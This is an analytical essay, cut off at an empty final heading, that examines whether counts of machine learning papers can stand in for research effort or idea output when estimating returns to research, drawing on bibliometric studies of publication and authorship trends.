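# Whether machine learning paper counts measure research effort, output or neither

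## What a paper count could measure, and the model it feeds

Machine learning researchers report most of their work in papers, which they post on preprint servers or present at annual conferences. The yearly number of papers at five leading AI conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026). People who model AI progress need to know how much research is being done and how much new knowledge it produces, but nobody records either directly. Paper counts are obvious candidates for measuring both because they are easy to obtain and go back decades. Whether they are a suitable measure of either depends on why the number of papers grows.

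Two hypothetical fields each start with 1,000 researchers who together publish 1,000 papers a year. Ten years later, each field publishes 2,000. In the first, the number of researchers has doubled and everybody works as before. In the second, the same 1,000 people carry out the same studies but split each one into two papers, a practice critics call salami slicing. A modeller using only the paper counts would record the same growth for both fields, even though only the first is doing more research.

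For the growing field, the modeller should enter twice the research effort, meaning the labour that people put into research in a period and, in some models, the equipment and computing too. Idea output, the new usable knowledge that research yields in a period, is harder to estimate. With 2,000 people, the field will probably find more than it did with 1,000, but perhaps not twice as much, because some of them will pursue the same result. For the slicing field, the modeller should enter no change in either quantity, even though the paper count has doubled. A paper count is a proxy, a measurable series that stands in for something nobody can observe directly, and it can rise when effort and idea output do not.

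In real fields, paper counts can grow for several reasons at once. Mathematics on the preprint server arXiv comes close to the thought experiment because its paper count doubled within a year. Contaldi (2026) counted 3,945 submissions in September 2025 and 8,203 in September 2026, leaving out papers with a computer science listing. About two-thirds of the growth came from more distinct authors, roughly 15% from smaller teams (the average paper went from 2.33 authors to 2.09), and the remaining 18% or so from authors putting their names to more papers each. This breakdown does not show whether a mathematics paper of 2026 contains as much work as one of 2025.

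### The law of motion

The model that these numbers feed goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Others have since applied it to single technologies such as computing hardware. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write this "law of motion" as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the level of the technology. For AI, one way to measure it is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method gets the same score with half the computing, A has doubled. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, which also represents idea output. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define an idea as something that improves the technology by a constant percentage, so a steady flow of ideas gives steady exponential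 growth. They admit this is a convenience, since ideas have no natural unit.

I is research effort. θ (theta) is a constant that converts effort, in whatever units it comes, into a rate of growth.

λ (lambda) describes how strongly progress responds to more effort at the same moment. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. If λ is 0.75, twice the effort gives only 1.68 times the growth rate, because researchers duplicate one another's work or because the extra recruits are less able. Economists call the duplication "stepping on toes". Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their benchmark and 0.75 as a check, and they report no consensus on the right value; network effects among researchers could even push it above 1.

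β (beta) describes how fast progress gets harder as the technology advances. With β at zero, past progress makes no difference, and a constant number of researchers can keep up exponential growth indefinitely. With β at 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort can deliver. Bloom and colleagues track this through research productivity, the growth rate of the technology divided by research effort. When β is positive, research productivity falls as A rises, and only a growing research effort can hold the growth rate steady.

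The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. It has a simple interpretation when A and I both grow at constant rates, which we can write g_A and g_I. The left-hand side of the law of motion is then a constant, so the right-hand side must be constant as well. But A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A, while I^λ grows at the rate λ × g_I. The two have to cancel:

λ × g_I = β × g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

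Suppose a technology improves by 20% a year while research effort grows by 40% a year. Then r = 20/40 = 0.5, and effort has to double twice for the technology to double once. The same data would fit λ = 1 with β = 2, or λ = 0.5 with β = 1, and we can't tell these apart from the two growth rates alone. In the data on US productivity and researcher numbers that Erdil and colleagues reanalysed, the two series have a correlation of 0.974, and 67 years of observations are only about as informative as three for separating λ from β, though the ratio r is much easier to estimate.

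If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort would rise in proportion to A, and the right-hand side of the law would become a constant times A^(λ−β). Each improvement would make the next one come faster if r were above 1, and progress would slow down if r were below 1.

Erdil and colleagues call dividing one growth rate by another the naive method. They think it is good enough for rough estimates, although for the chess engine Stockfish it gave nearly three times the value of a proper statistical fit. It fails when growth is far from steady, particularly if λ is small. Faults in either of the two data series also carry over into the result, and a paper count could serve as either series. Bloom and colleagues used medical publications to measure effort, and remarked that other studies had used publications to measure output.

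### Sharing out the credit for a paper

A modeller who wants to get from papers to people needs a rule for papers with several authors. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, a study of computer science publishing, define three such rules. Applied to one paper by three authors, they give these credits:

| Counting rule | First author | Second author | Third author | Total |
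|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| First-author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, note that whole counting is also called full, integer or total counting. The publication list on a researcher's CV follows this rule. First-author counting assumes that the first author is often the main contributor, which Waltman and van Eck note fails in fields that tend to list authors alphabetically. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018*, found 32 counting methods, 20 of which divide the credit for a paper according to each author's position in the list.

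For a whole field, the important difference is in the last column. Under whole counting the credits add up to more than the number of papers, a standard complaint against the rule that *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) records. Under fractional counting they add up exactly, and this gives Li and colleagues an identity:

papers = active authors × fractional papers per author

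Active authors are the distinct people named on at least one paper from a given source in a given year. This count excludes researchers who published only elsewhere or not at all that year, so it is just a proxy for the size of the research workforce.

A second identity is that fractional papers per author equal whole-count papers per author divided by average team size. If 1,000 active authors work in teams of three and each appears on three papers, there are 3,000 author appearances and 1,000 papers, or one fractional paper per person. If the teams grow to four and everyone appears on four papers, each author's whole count rises by a third, but the field still publishes 1,000 papers. Since coauthors per paper have been increasing in most of science, as Gauffriau notes, a rise in whole-count papers per author is weak evidence that people are producing more.

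The first identity also distinguishes the two imagined fields. In the growing field, the number of active authors doubles while fractional output per author stays at one. In the slicing field, the number of authors stays at 1,000 and fractional output per author doubles to two. But the identity can't distinguish the slicing field from one where the same 1,000 people actually carry out twice as many studies, because both would show 1,000 authors with two papers each. Separating those cases requires looking at what goes into a paper.

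### Errors that cancel and errors that drift

No proxy is exact, but estimating r doesn't require an exact one. Suppose a paper count equals research effort multiplied by some factor c, the number of papers produced per unit of effort. The growth rate of the count is then the growth rate of effort plus the growth rate of c. If c stays the same from year to year, the count grows at the same rate as effort, whatever the size of c, and the constant θ in the law of motion absorbs c. We therefore don't need to know how many months of work go into a paper, as long as that number was the same in 2014 as in 2024. A constant delay between doing the work and publishing it is also harmless when growth is steady.

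If c changes over time, it biases the estimate of r. In the earlier example, the technology improves by 20% a year while effort grows by 40%. If researchers also produce 10% more papers each year from the same amount of work, the paper count grows by about 50% a year, and the estimate of r is 0.4 instead of the true 0.5. In the slicing field, effort did not grow at all, but a doubling of the paper count over ten years looks like effort growth of about 7% a year.

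The direction of the error depends on what the count is used to measure. A modeller who uses papers to measure effort will see a lot of extra effort in the slicing field but no extra output, and will conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. One who uses papers to measure idea output, and measures effort by counting researchers, will conclude that researchers are becoming twice as productive. Using the paper count for both doesn't solve the problem, because output divided by effort would then equal one whatever happened in the field.

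Drift can come from the measurement as easily as from the researchers. Economists have used patents to measure both the input and the output of research, and Erdil and colleagues warn that a change in patent law can change the number of filings without any change in the research. Incomplete coverage can also cause drift. Bloom and colleagues single out series that miss a lot of research in their early years and then gradually catch up, because these show growth that never took place. In their study of computer chips, they therefore added up the spending of several dozen firms, including once-prominent ones such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Intel made up only 0.4% of that total in 1971. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014 when measured on the full set of firms, but would have fallen by a factor of 347 on Intel alone. A list of today's leading conferences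 is a fairly narrow measure of machine learning research, and a narrow measure of a young field tends to grow faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base.

In the figures from Coakley and colleagues, the 1,206 papers of 2014 come from four venues and the 12,026 of 2024 from five, because IJCAI held no conference in 2014. The two totals imply a continuously compounded growth rate of about 23% a year. If a 2014 meeting had added 300 papers, a number invented for illustration, the rate would be about 21%. If papers stand in for effort and the technology improves by 20% a year, including those 300 papers would raise r from 0.87 to 0.96.

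## Paper counts as a measure of research effort

Economists usually measure research effort in money rather than papers. For computer chips and crops, Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the average income of male college graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This figure covers equipment as well as people, because it is based on the whole research budget. It also gives less weight to less able researchers, provided that employers pay them less. Spending on medical research is hard to break down by disease, so for cancer and heart disease they counted publications instead.

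### Medicine: publications in, years of life out

Publications in PubMed, a database of medical literature, carry subject headings from a controlled vocabulary. Bloom and colleagues took every publication with the heading "Neoplasms" as a unit of cancer research, and did the same with "Breast Neoplasms" and "Heart Diseases". They also made a narrower count, limited to publications that report clinical trials. For the output of research they used years of life saved:

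years of life saved = share of deaths due to the disease × years of life lost per death × percentage fall in the disease's death rate

Suppose a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, each death costs 12 years of life on average, and the death rate falls by 2%. The gain is 0.25 × 12 × 0.02 = 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people. Research productivity is this gain divided by the number of publications. The results cover 1975 to 2006 for the two cancer categories and 1968 to 2011 for heart disease:

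| Disease | Growth in all publications | Fall in research productivity | Growth in trial publications | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

Research productivity fell in every row, but the size of the fall depends heavily on which papers are counted. For all cancers, it fell by a factor of 1.2 using the broad count and 4.8 using the narrow one, although both counts come from the same database and the output is the same. The result also depends on the period, since research productivity rose in both cancer categories until the mid-1980s. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain per cancer trial publication fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one.

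The result for all cancers on the broad count is particularly fragile. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 partly because their usual measure, spending divided by wages, already allows for less able recruits. Publication counts don't, so a lower λ is easier to justify here than in their other cases. The table implies that years of life saved rose by a factor of about 2.9 (3.5 divided by 1.2). If λ is 0.75, a 3.5-fold rise in publications represents only a 2.6-fold rise in effort, and research productivity rises by about 14% instead of falling. The other five results would still show a decline.

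In their 2021 essay *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object mainly to how Bloom and colleagues measure output. Bloom and colleagues usually define an idea as a constant percentage improvement, but for medicine they let each idea add a constant amount to life expectancy, because it has historically risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues calculate that medical research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 1.9 if ideas were percentage gains, and risen by a factor of 1.2 if life expectancy grew with the logarithm of the number of ideas. A chapter in an OECD book describes the same dispute over crops. When a constant research effort adds the same number of bushels every year, the percentage growth rate falls, and people disagree about whether this means that ideas have become harder to find.

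Guzey and colleagues also found that the death rates were inconsistent. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues used deaths among people already diagnosed. For heart disease, they used deaths among everyone aged 55 to 64, since much of the decline in deaths came from fewer people developing the disease. Heart disease researchers therefore get credit if 10% fewer people develop the disease, but cancer researchers get none for a similar drop in cancer.

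In their published response, Bloom and colleagues argue that if even linear progress takes exponentially growing research effort, then exponential progress must be getting harder. This is a good defence of their thesis about the direction of the trend, but it is less help to a modeller who needs the size of r. Bloom and colleagues give no value of β for the diseases, because it would depend on the units of output. Benchmark scores in machine learning have the same problem, since going from 90% to 95% raises accuracy by less than 6% but halves the number of errors.

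The medical case is therefore a precedent for using papers as an input, but it provides no estimate of r. It is also a weak test of the method. Bloom and colleagues cite Lichtenberg (2017), who found that the number of publications on cancers at different sites in the body correlated with later mortality and years of life saved. We would expect that correlation just as much if papers measure ideas as if they measure effort.

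### Machine learning: counting the authors

Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, applied a similar method to machine learning in his 2020 master's dissertation. He compared research effort with progress on 93 benchmarks, which are standard tests such as classifying the images in a fixed dataset. He measured effort by counting the unique authors who published on each topic in Web of Science, an index of scholarly literature, and on arXiv. According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a What's New Under the Sun essay on the economics of innovation, effort in computer vision rose by an order of magnitude while the rate of progress did not increase. The results for natural language processing and for machine learning on graphs were similar.

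Besiroglu estimated that research productivity fell by between 4% and 26% a year, depending on the subfield and the statistical model. Research productivity halves in about 17 years at the slowest of these rates and in less than three at the fastest.

Counting authors rather than papers makes sense for measuring effort, because a paper count also grows when the same people write more papers each. If the number of authors grows by 20% a year, papers per author grow by 5%, and the technology improves at a steady rate, research productivity falls by 20% a year when effort is measured by authors and by 25% when it is measured by papers. The extra five points come from each author writing more papers, not from ideas getting harder to find.

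Author counts also have faults. A student who helped with one paper counts as much as a full-time scientist with ten. If teams start listing engineers as authors when they would once have thanked them in the acknowledgements, the number of authors rises even though nobody new has joined.

### What has to hold for papers to track effort

A modeller who uses the papers themselves has to assume more. Let N be the number of papers in the count, m the share of them that bear on the technology in question, e the effort behind each paper, and s the share of the relevant research that people publish. Research effort is then

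I = e × m × N / s

and its growth rate is the growth rate of N, plus those of e and m, minus that of s. The count grows at the same rate as effort if e, m and s stay constant, or if their changes happen to cancel. The case for papers as an input therefore rests on four premises:

1. The effort behind each paper is steady.
2. Researchers publish a steady share of their work.
3. The papers in the count are the ones that move the technology, or at least a steady share of them are.
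4. Labour is the main input to research.

Erdil and colleagues list four ways an input series can be wrong but offer no solution to any of them. The series can omit other causes of progress, such as spillovers from neighbouring fields or better equipment. It can include too few researchers or too many. If it measures spending, it can rise with prices even when the amount of research doesn't. If it counts patents, it can change because patent law changed.

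One advantage of paper counts over spending is that higher salaries don't inflate them. If companies bid against one another for the same machine learning researchers and salaries double, spending on research doubles too, but the number of papers doesn't change. Dividing spending by the average income of college graduates would not correct for the increase, because other graduates' pay has not doubled.

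Paper counts have the same problem as patent counts. They can rise without anyone doing more research, for example when a conference raises its acceptance rate or a field starts posting workshop papers on arXiv. Erdil and colleagues explain that this kind of noise makes the estimate of λ very low, because the technology doesn't respond to changes in the supposed input.

### The effort behind a paper, and the people who supply it

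Splitting studies into smaller papers and using better tools both reduce the effort behind each paper. But effort per paper can also rise. Bloom and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones (2009), who found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams. He argued that people need to learn more and more before they can advance the frontier. If the same holds for scientific papers, each one rests on more years of training than it used to, and paper counts understate the growth in effort.

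One option is to count only papers of a fairly uniform kind, as Bloom and colleagues did with clinical trials. This excludes letters, reviews and commentary, but the amount of work per paper can still vary, since a trial may enrol fifty patients or five thousand.

Differences in researchers' ability are a more difficult problem. Suppose that a field grows from 1,000 people to 2,000 over ten years and that the newcomers are half as productive as the original members. Headcount grows by 6.9% a year, but effective effort rises only by half, or 4.1% a year. If the technology improves by 4% a year, r is 0.58 when calculated from headcount and 0.99 when calculated from effective effort. A value of 0.58 suggests strongly diminishing returns, while 0.99 is almost at the threshold where automated research could sustain its own pace.

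Dividing spending by wages is supposed to correct for this, but Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2023), who doubt that it fully does. They argue that the marginal researcher may be less productive than the average one in ways the adjustment misses, so average ability falls as the workforce grows.

Guzey and colleagues make a similar objection with examples from the history of computing. Steve Wozniak could design computers with half as many chips as the companies selling them used. In 1976 he earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, while the average man with a four-year degree earned $20,516. At Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in 1956, William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, had the highest salary, which was only five times the lowest.

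They then imagine that ten exceptional people produce all the ideas behind chip progress. A software company hires them away, and the chip industry replaces them with 1,000 ordinary researchers, each paid a fifth as much. The wage bill rises 20-fold, which Bloom and colleagues would record as a 20-fold increase in effort. Examples like these show that pay can be a poor guide to ability, but a growth rate is biased only if the mix of ability changes over time, and Guzey and colleagues say they have no solid data on this.

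Unlike a count of authors, a paper count automatically adjusts for ability if weaker researchers write fewer papers. It doesn't if they write just as many papers but less useful ones. A modeller who uses an ability-adjusted measure of effort should not combine it with a λ that already allows for less able recruits, because that would count the same loss twice.

### Research that stays unpublished

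Companies don't have to publish their research. Paper counts could still track changes in research effort if the unpublished share stayed constant, but there is little reason to expect that in a field where research has moved between universities and companies and where a new method can be worth a lot of money.

Direct evidence on this is poor. Around 2020, Britz estimated in *Replication Issues in AI research* that deep learning paper submissions had grown about fivefold over the preceding few years. He guessed that the number of people working on something related to AI, including those who do not publish, had grown 10- to 25-fold. If both figures were right, papers per person would have fallen to between a fifth and a half of the earlier level. But these are one practitioner's rough numbers, and many of the people he had in mind were probably applying existing methods rather than looking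 for new ones.

Paper counts understate growth in research effort if researchers publish a shrinking share of their work. The paper count for leading AI conferences grew by about 23% a year between 2014 and 2024. If the published share had fallen from 80% to 40% over that decade, effort would have grown by about 30% a year. For a technology improving at 20% a year, r (the technology's growth rate divided by that of effort) would drop from 0.87 to 0.67.

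Growing secrecy therefore makes a modeller too optimistic about the returns to research. Splitting studies into more papers does the opposite. Both can happen in the same decade, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out exactly.

### Which papers move the technology

Someone who wants to explain progress in image classification could count papers on image classification, papers on computer vision, or all machine learning papers. Erdil and colleagues describe the same choice for chess engines, where the input could be the people working on the leading engines or everyone who researches game-playing programs.

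The choice of which research to count can determine whether research productivity appears to rise or fall. Bloom and colleagues found that research on improving cotton seed grew 10.6-fold between 1969 and 2009, and on this measure research productivity fell by a factor of 3.8. When they added research on protecting the crop from weeds and pests, effort grew only 1.7-fold, and research productivity rose by 1.3% a year. For corn, research productivity fell on both measures, but effort grew 23-fold on the narrow measure and 5.3-fold on the broad one.

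"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" includes a narrow measure of research on packing more transistors onto a chip, the subject of Moore's law. It weights each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. Intel's share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The weighting reduces the growth in effort since 1971 from a factor of 18 to a factor of 8. Filtering a set of papers by subject would likewise limit the measure to relevant research.

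Guzey and colleagues think that even the narrow measure takes in too much, because many semiconductor patents deal with sensors, solar cells and other devices that have little to do with transistor density. Among the largest contributors to the 2014 total were Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips but leave the manufacturing to others. Guzey and colleagues go on to show how the entire increase could disappear:

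- If half of the remaining semiconductor research is irrelevant to density, the factor of 8 becomes 4.
- If the typical researcher has slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, and produces a quarter as many ideas, it becomes 1.
- If older and more bureaucratic firms make it twice as hard to get an idea into production, it becomes 0.5, and ideas have become easier to find.

They present this as an exercise and don't believe that the true increase was zero. In response, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone thinks the number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. What's New Under the Sun similarly replies that if research were as productive as ever, the share of semiconductor research devoted to density would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015.

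These replies are convincing about the direction of the trend, but not about its size. Chip density grew by 35% a year, so with λ at 1, the baseline measure of effort gives an r (the returns to research) of about 5. The narrow measure gives about 7, and removing half of the remaining research would raise r to about 11. Research productivity falls in all three cases, but r varies by about a factor of two. For AI, where the question is often whether r is above or below 1, an error of that size could change the answer.

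Sometimes nobody can find a set of researchers that matches the technology. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light but gave up because they did not know how to build one series covering the research on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which all contributed. They also left out gene sequencing, partly because cheaper computing had driven so much of its progress. Guzey and colleagues reply that cheaper computing must have helped nearly every field, including chip-making. It has certainly helped machine learning, where part of the progress on a benchmark may come from faster chips rather than the work of the people who wrote the papers.

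Bloom and colleagues point out that unrecorded help from other fields makes researchers look more productive, so such help can't by itself explain a fall in measured research productivity. It would produce a spurious fall only if it had shrunk over the period. However, if outside help grew steadily, an estimate of r would be too high, because it would include the effects of that help as well as the returns to the field's own effort.

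### When researchers are not the main input

Machine learning researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Erdil and colleagues give computing power for experiments as an example of a missing input, because its growth may contribute to software progress alongside the number of researchers.

Bloom and colleagues have a theoretical reason for expressing all research inputs as a number of people. In the growth models they test, researchers' equipment gets better as the economy grows, so a constant number of researchers should be able to keep up a constant rate of progress. This assumes that the equipment improves at roughly the pace of the whole economy, which is a poor assumption for computers because chip density grew by 35% a year while overall US productivity grew by about 1.5%.

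Suppose effort combines labour and computing with equal weights, so that its growth rate is the average of the two. If the number of researchers grows by 20% a year and their computing by 60%, effort grows by 40%. For a technology improving at 20% a year, r is 1 if the modeller counts only researchers and 0.5 if the modeller also counts computing. The equal weights are arbitrary, and the right ones depend on how easily people can substitute for experiments.

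A paper count may reflect computing as well as labour, and so pick up some of the growth in computing that an author count misses. Someone with twice as many processors can run more experiments and perhaps write more papers. But extra computing raises the count only if it leads to more papers. A team that uses ten times as much computing on a single training run, and describes it in one paper, still adds only one paper to the count.

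A modeller could in principle choose among papers, authors, spending and computing by testing which best fits the law of motion. Erdil and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard, that a measure should fit the data significantly better than a model with λ set to zero, in which research effort has no effect on progress. They report that often no measure of inputs meets this standard. The modeller then has to choose between papers and the alternatives using knowledge of how the field works and publishes.

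## Whether researchers now publish more papers each

If researchers each publish as many papers as they used to, the numbers of papers and authors grow at the same rate, and a modeller can use either to measure effort. Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether researchers now publish more each. *Position* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that large AI conferences have become unsustainable, reports that publication rates in AI doubled within a decade to more than 4.5 papers per person a year. Li and colleagues find that growth in the number of authors accounts for nearly all the growth in computer science papers. If they are right, almost none of that growth comes from authors publishing more papers each.

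### Papers per professor

Chen and colleagues use CSRankings, a public dataset of publications at leading computer science conferences and the professors active in each area. For each year from 2015 to 2024, they divide the number of AI papers by the number of "effective faculties", where each professor counts as one, split equally among the areas they work in. On this measure, the number of AI professors nearly doubled over the decade. Papers per professor also doubled, so the number of papers, which reached 21,400 in 2024, must have roughly quadrupled.

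The abstract calls this ratio a per-author publication rate, but the denominator leaves out students, postdocs and company researchers. At 4.5 papers each, 21,400 papers correspond to fewer than 4,800 effective professors. NeurIPS alone had more than 13,000 distinct authors in 2023, according to *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024). The calculation therefore omits most of the people who write AI papers.

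Splitting professors between areas can also raise the ratio. If a professor who publishes four papers a year, all in AI, adds one on databases, she counts as only half an AI professor, and her ratio rises from four AI papers per effective professor to eight. Chen and colleagues also don't specify whether their count includes papers with no professor among the authors. If it does, every paper written entirely inside a company adds to the number of papers but not to the number of professors.

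### Papers per author

Li and colleagues divide by everyone who wrote a paper. Taking logarithms turns their identity, papers = active authors × fractional papers per author, into a sum:

log growth of papers = log growth of authors + log growth of fractional output per author

The author share is the logarithm of the growth factor for authors divided by the logarithm of the growth factor for papers. It is 100% when output per author stays the same and above 100% when output per author falls, because the number of authors is then growing faster than the number of papers. At the ICLR conference, for example, submissions grew 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025, while the number of distinct authors grew 25.0-fold. The logarithms are 3.174 and 3.219, so the author share is 101.4%.

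For computer science preprints on arXiv, Li and colleagues compare the averages of two three-year periods:

| Measure | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per author, whole counting | 1.54 | 2.36 | +53% |
| Authors per paper | 2.64 | 4.75 | +80% |
| Papers per author, fractional counting | 0.58 | 0.50 | −15% |

The last row is the first row divided by the second. The average author now publishes one and a half times as many papers a year as in the early 2010s, but the number of authors per paper has grown faster, so each author's share of the total has shrunk.

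The results for AI are similar. Li and colleagues group eight arXiv categories under "Broad AI", including machine learning, computer vision, language and robotics. Between the same two periods, whole-count output per author rose by 69.5%, team size rose by 87.2%, and fractional output fell by 9.5%. The author share of paper growth was 102.7% with fractional counting and 97.4% with first-author counting. The growth rates they report imply that these categories had about 42 times as many papers and 46 times as many authors in the later period.

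Growth in the number of authors still accounted for most of the increase in all computer science preprints between 2022 and 2025, when AI writing tools spread quickly. Its share was 98.9% with fractional counting and 91.1% with first-author counting, which calculates total papers as the number of distinct first authors times the average number of papers each leads. Under first-author counting, the remaining 8.9% came from people leading more papers each, a modest change but a larger one than in the long-run comparison.

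Formal publications show an even larger decline than preprints do, so an unrepresentative preprint server is unlikely to explain these results. In DBLP, an index of computer science journals and conferences, fractional output per author fell by 18.5% between 2010 and 2023. Miscounted authors are also an unlikely explanation. Cleaning up and matching author names changed the arXiv author count for 2025 by only 1.4%. For ICLR, Li and colleagues identified people by name alone, so two people with the same name count as one author. That mistake becomes more common as a field grows and makes output per author look higher than it is, so it can't explain a decline.

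### A laboratory with twice as many students

The two studies are consistent with each other because they divide the number of papers by different groups of people. Suppose a laboratory has one professor and ten students. The students work in pairs, each pair finishes one paper a year, and the professor is a coauthor on all of them. Ten years later, the laboratory has twenty students who work in the same way.

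| | Start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 1 | 1 |
| Students | 10 | 20 |
| Papers a year | 5 | 10 |
| Papers per professor | 5 | 10 |
| Papers per author | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Papers per professor have doubled, as in the figures from Chen and colleagues. Papers per author have risen only slightly, and only because there is still just one professor. Each student still appears on one paper a year and gets a third of the credit for it. A modeller who measured effort by the number of professors would wrongly conclude that effort had not grown and that researchers had become twice as productive. Counts of papers or authors would both show, roughly correctly, that twice as many people are doing the work.

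Student numbers have grown faster than faculty numbers. Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019), in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science*, cite survey data on 104 North American computing departments. Between 2003 and 2014, the number of doctorates awarded each year rose from 670 to 1,404, while tenure-track professors increased from 2,714 to 3,176. Doctorates per professor therefore rose by 79%. If the number of papers per doctorate had stayed the same, papers per professor would also have risen by 79%.

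These figures cover all of computer science and end just before the period Chen and colleagues studied, so they make the explanation plausible but don't prove that larger groups account for the entire doubling in AI. Blackburn and colleagues expected professors with more students to publish more, and concluded that these professors were not doing so. However, they had no separate count of professors' papers. They tracked everyone whose publications spanned at least five years, including researchers in companies and government.

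Papers per professor is still useful for studying pressure on academics and conferences, which is Chen and colleagues' main concern, because a professor who supervises twice as many papers probably has a heavier workload. But modellers can't use it to measure how much each researcher produces.

### The longer record

Papers per author were already falling before the deep learning boom. Blackburn and colleagues studied conference and workshop papers sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Between 1990 and 2012, the number of papers a year rose 5.5-fold, from 2,650 to 14,521, while the number of authors rose 7.3-fold, from 4,865 to 35,725. That is 0.54 papers per author in 1990 and 0.41 in 2012. By Li and colleagues' formula, the author share of growth was about 117%.

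Publication lists got longer at the same time, as in the later arXiv data. The average author appeared on 1.2 papers in 1990 and 1.4 in 2012, but the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.1 to 3.4. Blackburn and colleagues warn that one person sometimes appears in their data under several spellings, which inflates the number of authors. This would exaggerate the decline only if such errors became more common over time.

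Other sciences have a similar history. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, followed 41,427 researchers who first published between 1900 and 1998, and counted the papers each published in the first fifteen years of their career. They chose authors with three or more initials to avoid confusing people with the same name. Papers per person increased, particularly in recent decades, but the number of coauthors increased faster. After adjusting for coauthorship, they found no overall increase in papers per person in any discipline.

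Their adjustment is rougher than true fractional counting because they divide each person's total by the average team size. Suppose a researcher has one paper by a team of two and another by a team of eight. Fractional counting gives 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625 papers, but their method gives 2/5 = 0.4. If team sizes have become more varied, the shortcut would understate recent output.

But first-author papers, which need no such adjustment, did not increase overall either, though they did in chemistry and the earth sciences. In chemistry, researchers who started around 1980 published about three first-author papers over fifteen years, while those who started in the late 1990s published about five.

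Fanelli and Larivière conclude that fears of a literature flooded with sliced-up studies are wrong or exaggerated. Their evidence counts against the idea that researchers in general have been splitting their work into more and more papers. It is weaker evidence about how much work goes into each paper, because output per person could also stay flat if people sliced up their studies while spending less of their time on research. They suggest that other duties, such as grant applications, may now take up more of researchers' time. The youngest researchers they studied began publishing in 1998, long before most of today's machine learning literature appeared.

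### Changes behind the stable average

An average can stay the same while most of the people in it change. Li and colleagues sorted everyone who posted a computer science preprint in 2021 or 2025 according to whether they were active in each year:

| Group | People | Fractional papers each, 2021 | Fractional papers each, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 |
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 |
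| Returning after a gap | 36,574 | – | 0.493 |
| Active in 2021 only | 87,539 | 0.342 | – |

Authors active in both 2021 and 2025 increased their output by 41.3%, but average output across all active authors fell by 1%, from 0.498 to 0.493. More than half of those active in 2021 had no preprint in 2025, and about two-thirds of those active in 2025 were new. The newcomers averaged only a third as much as the continuing authors, which lowered the overall average by almost exactly as much as the continuing authors raised it.

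Author growth therefore explains nearly all paper growth only in an accounting sense, which doesn't rule out an effect from higher individual output. Multiplying out the table gives about 77,500 papers in 2021 and 152,200 in 2025. Continuing authors produced about 19,700 more papers in 2025 than in 2021, about a quarter of the net increase. If their output had stayed at its 2021 level and other authors had published what they actually did, the 2025 total would have been 13% lower.

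The 41.3% increase may not be a rise in productivity, because people also publish more as their careers advance. A student in 2021 who leads a group in 2025, for example, will usually appear on more papers. In a hypothetical field, everyone earns credit for 0.3 papers a year as a student and 0.9 a few years later, and then leaves. If equal numbers join and leave, the average is always 0.6, even though every continuing author triples their output, as earlier generations did. To separate career stage from a real change, we would need to compare the 41.3% with the increase over an earlier four-year period.

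Li and colleagues provide some comparisons at a fixed level of experience. Among people posting their first computer science preprint, the share whose credit for the year added up to less than a quarter of a paper rose from 47.2% in 2021 to 57.1% in 2025. Among those who had started four or more years earlier, it rose from 19.9% to 27.3%. Nine-tenths of all these low-output authors in 2025 had only one paper, with at least five names on it. Larger teams have thus left many more people, including experienced ones, with a small share of credit.

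Some established authors have increased their output more than their peers. Li and colleagues ranked authors by the number of papers they led in 2018–2020 and followed the top 5% who were still leading papers in both 2021 and 2025. Their average rose by about a third, while the median stayed at two papers a year. A minority of the group produced the increase, so the average doesn't describe a typical senior researcher.

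### Very prolific authors

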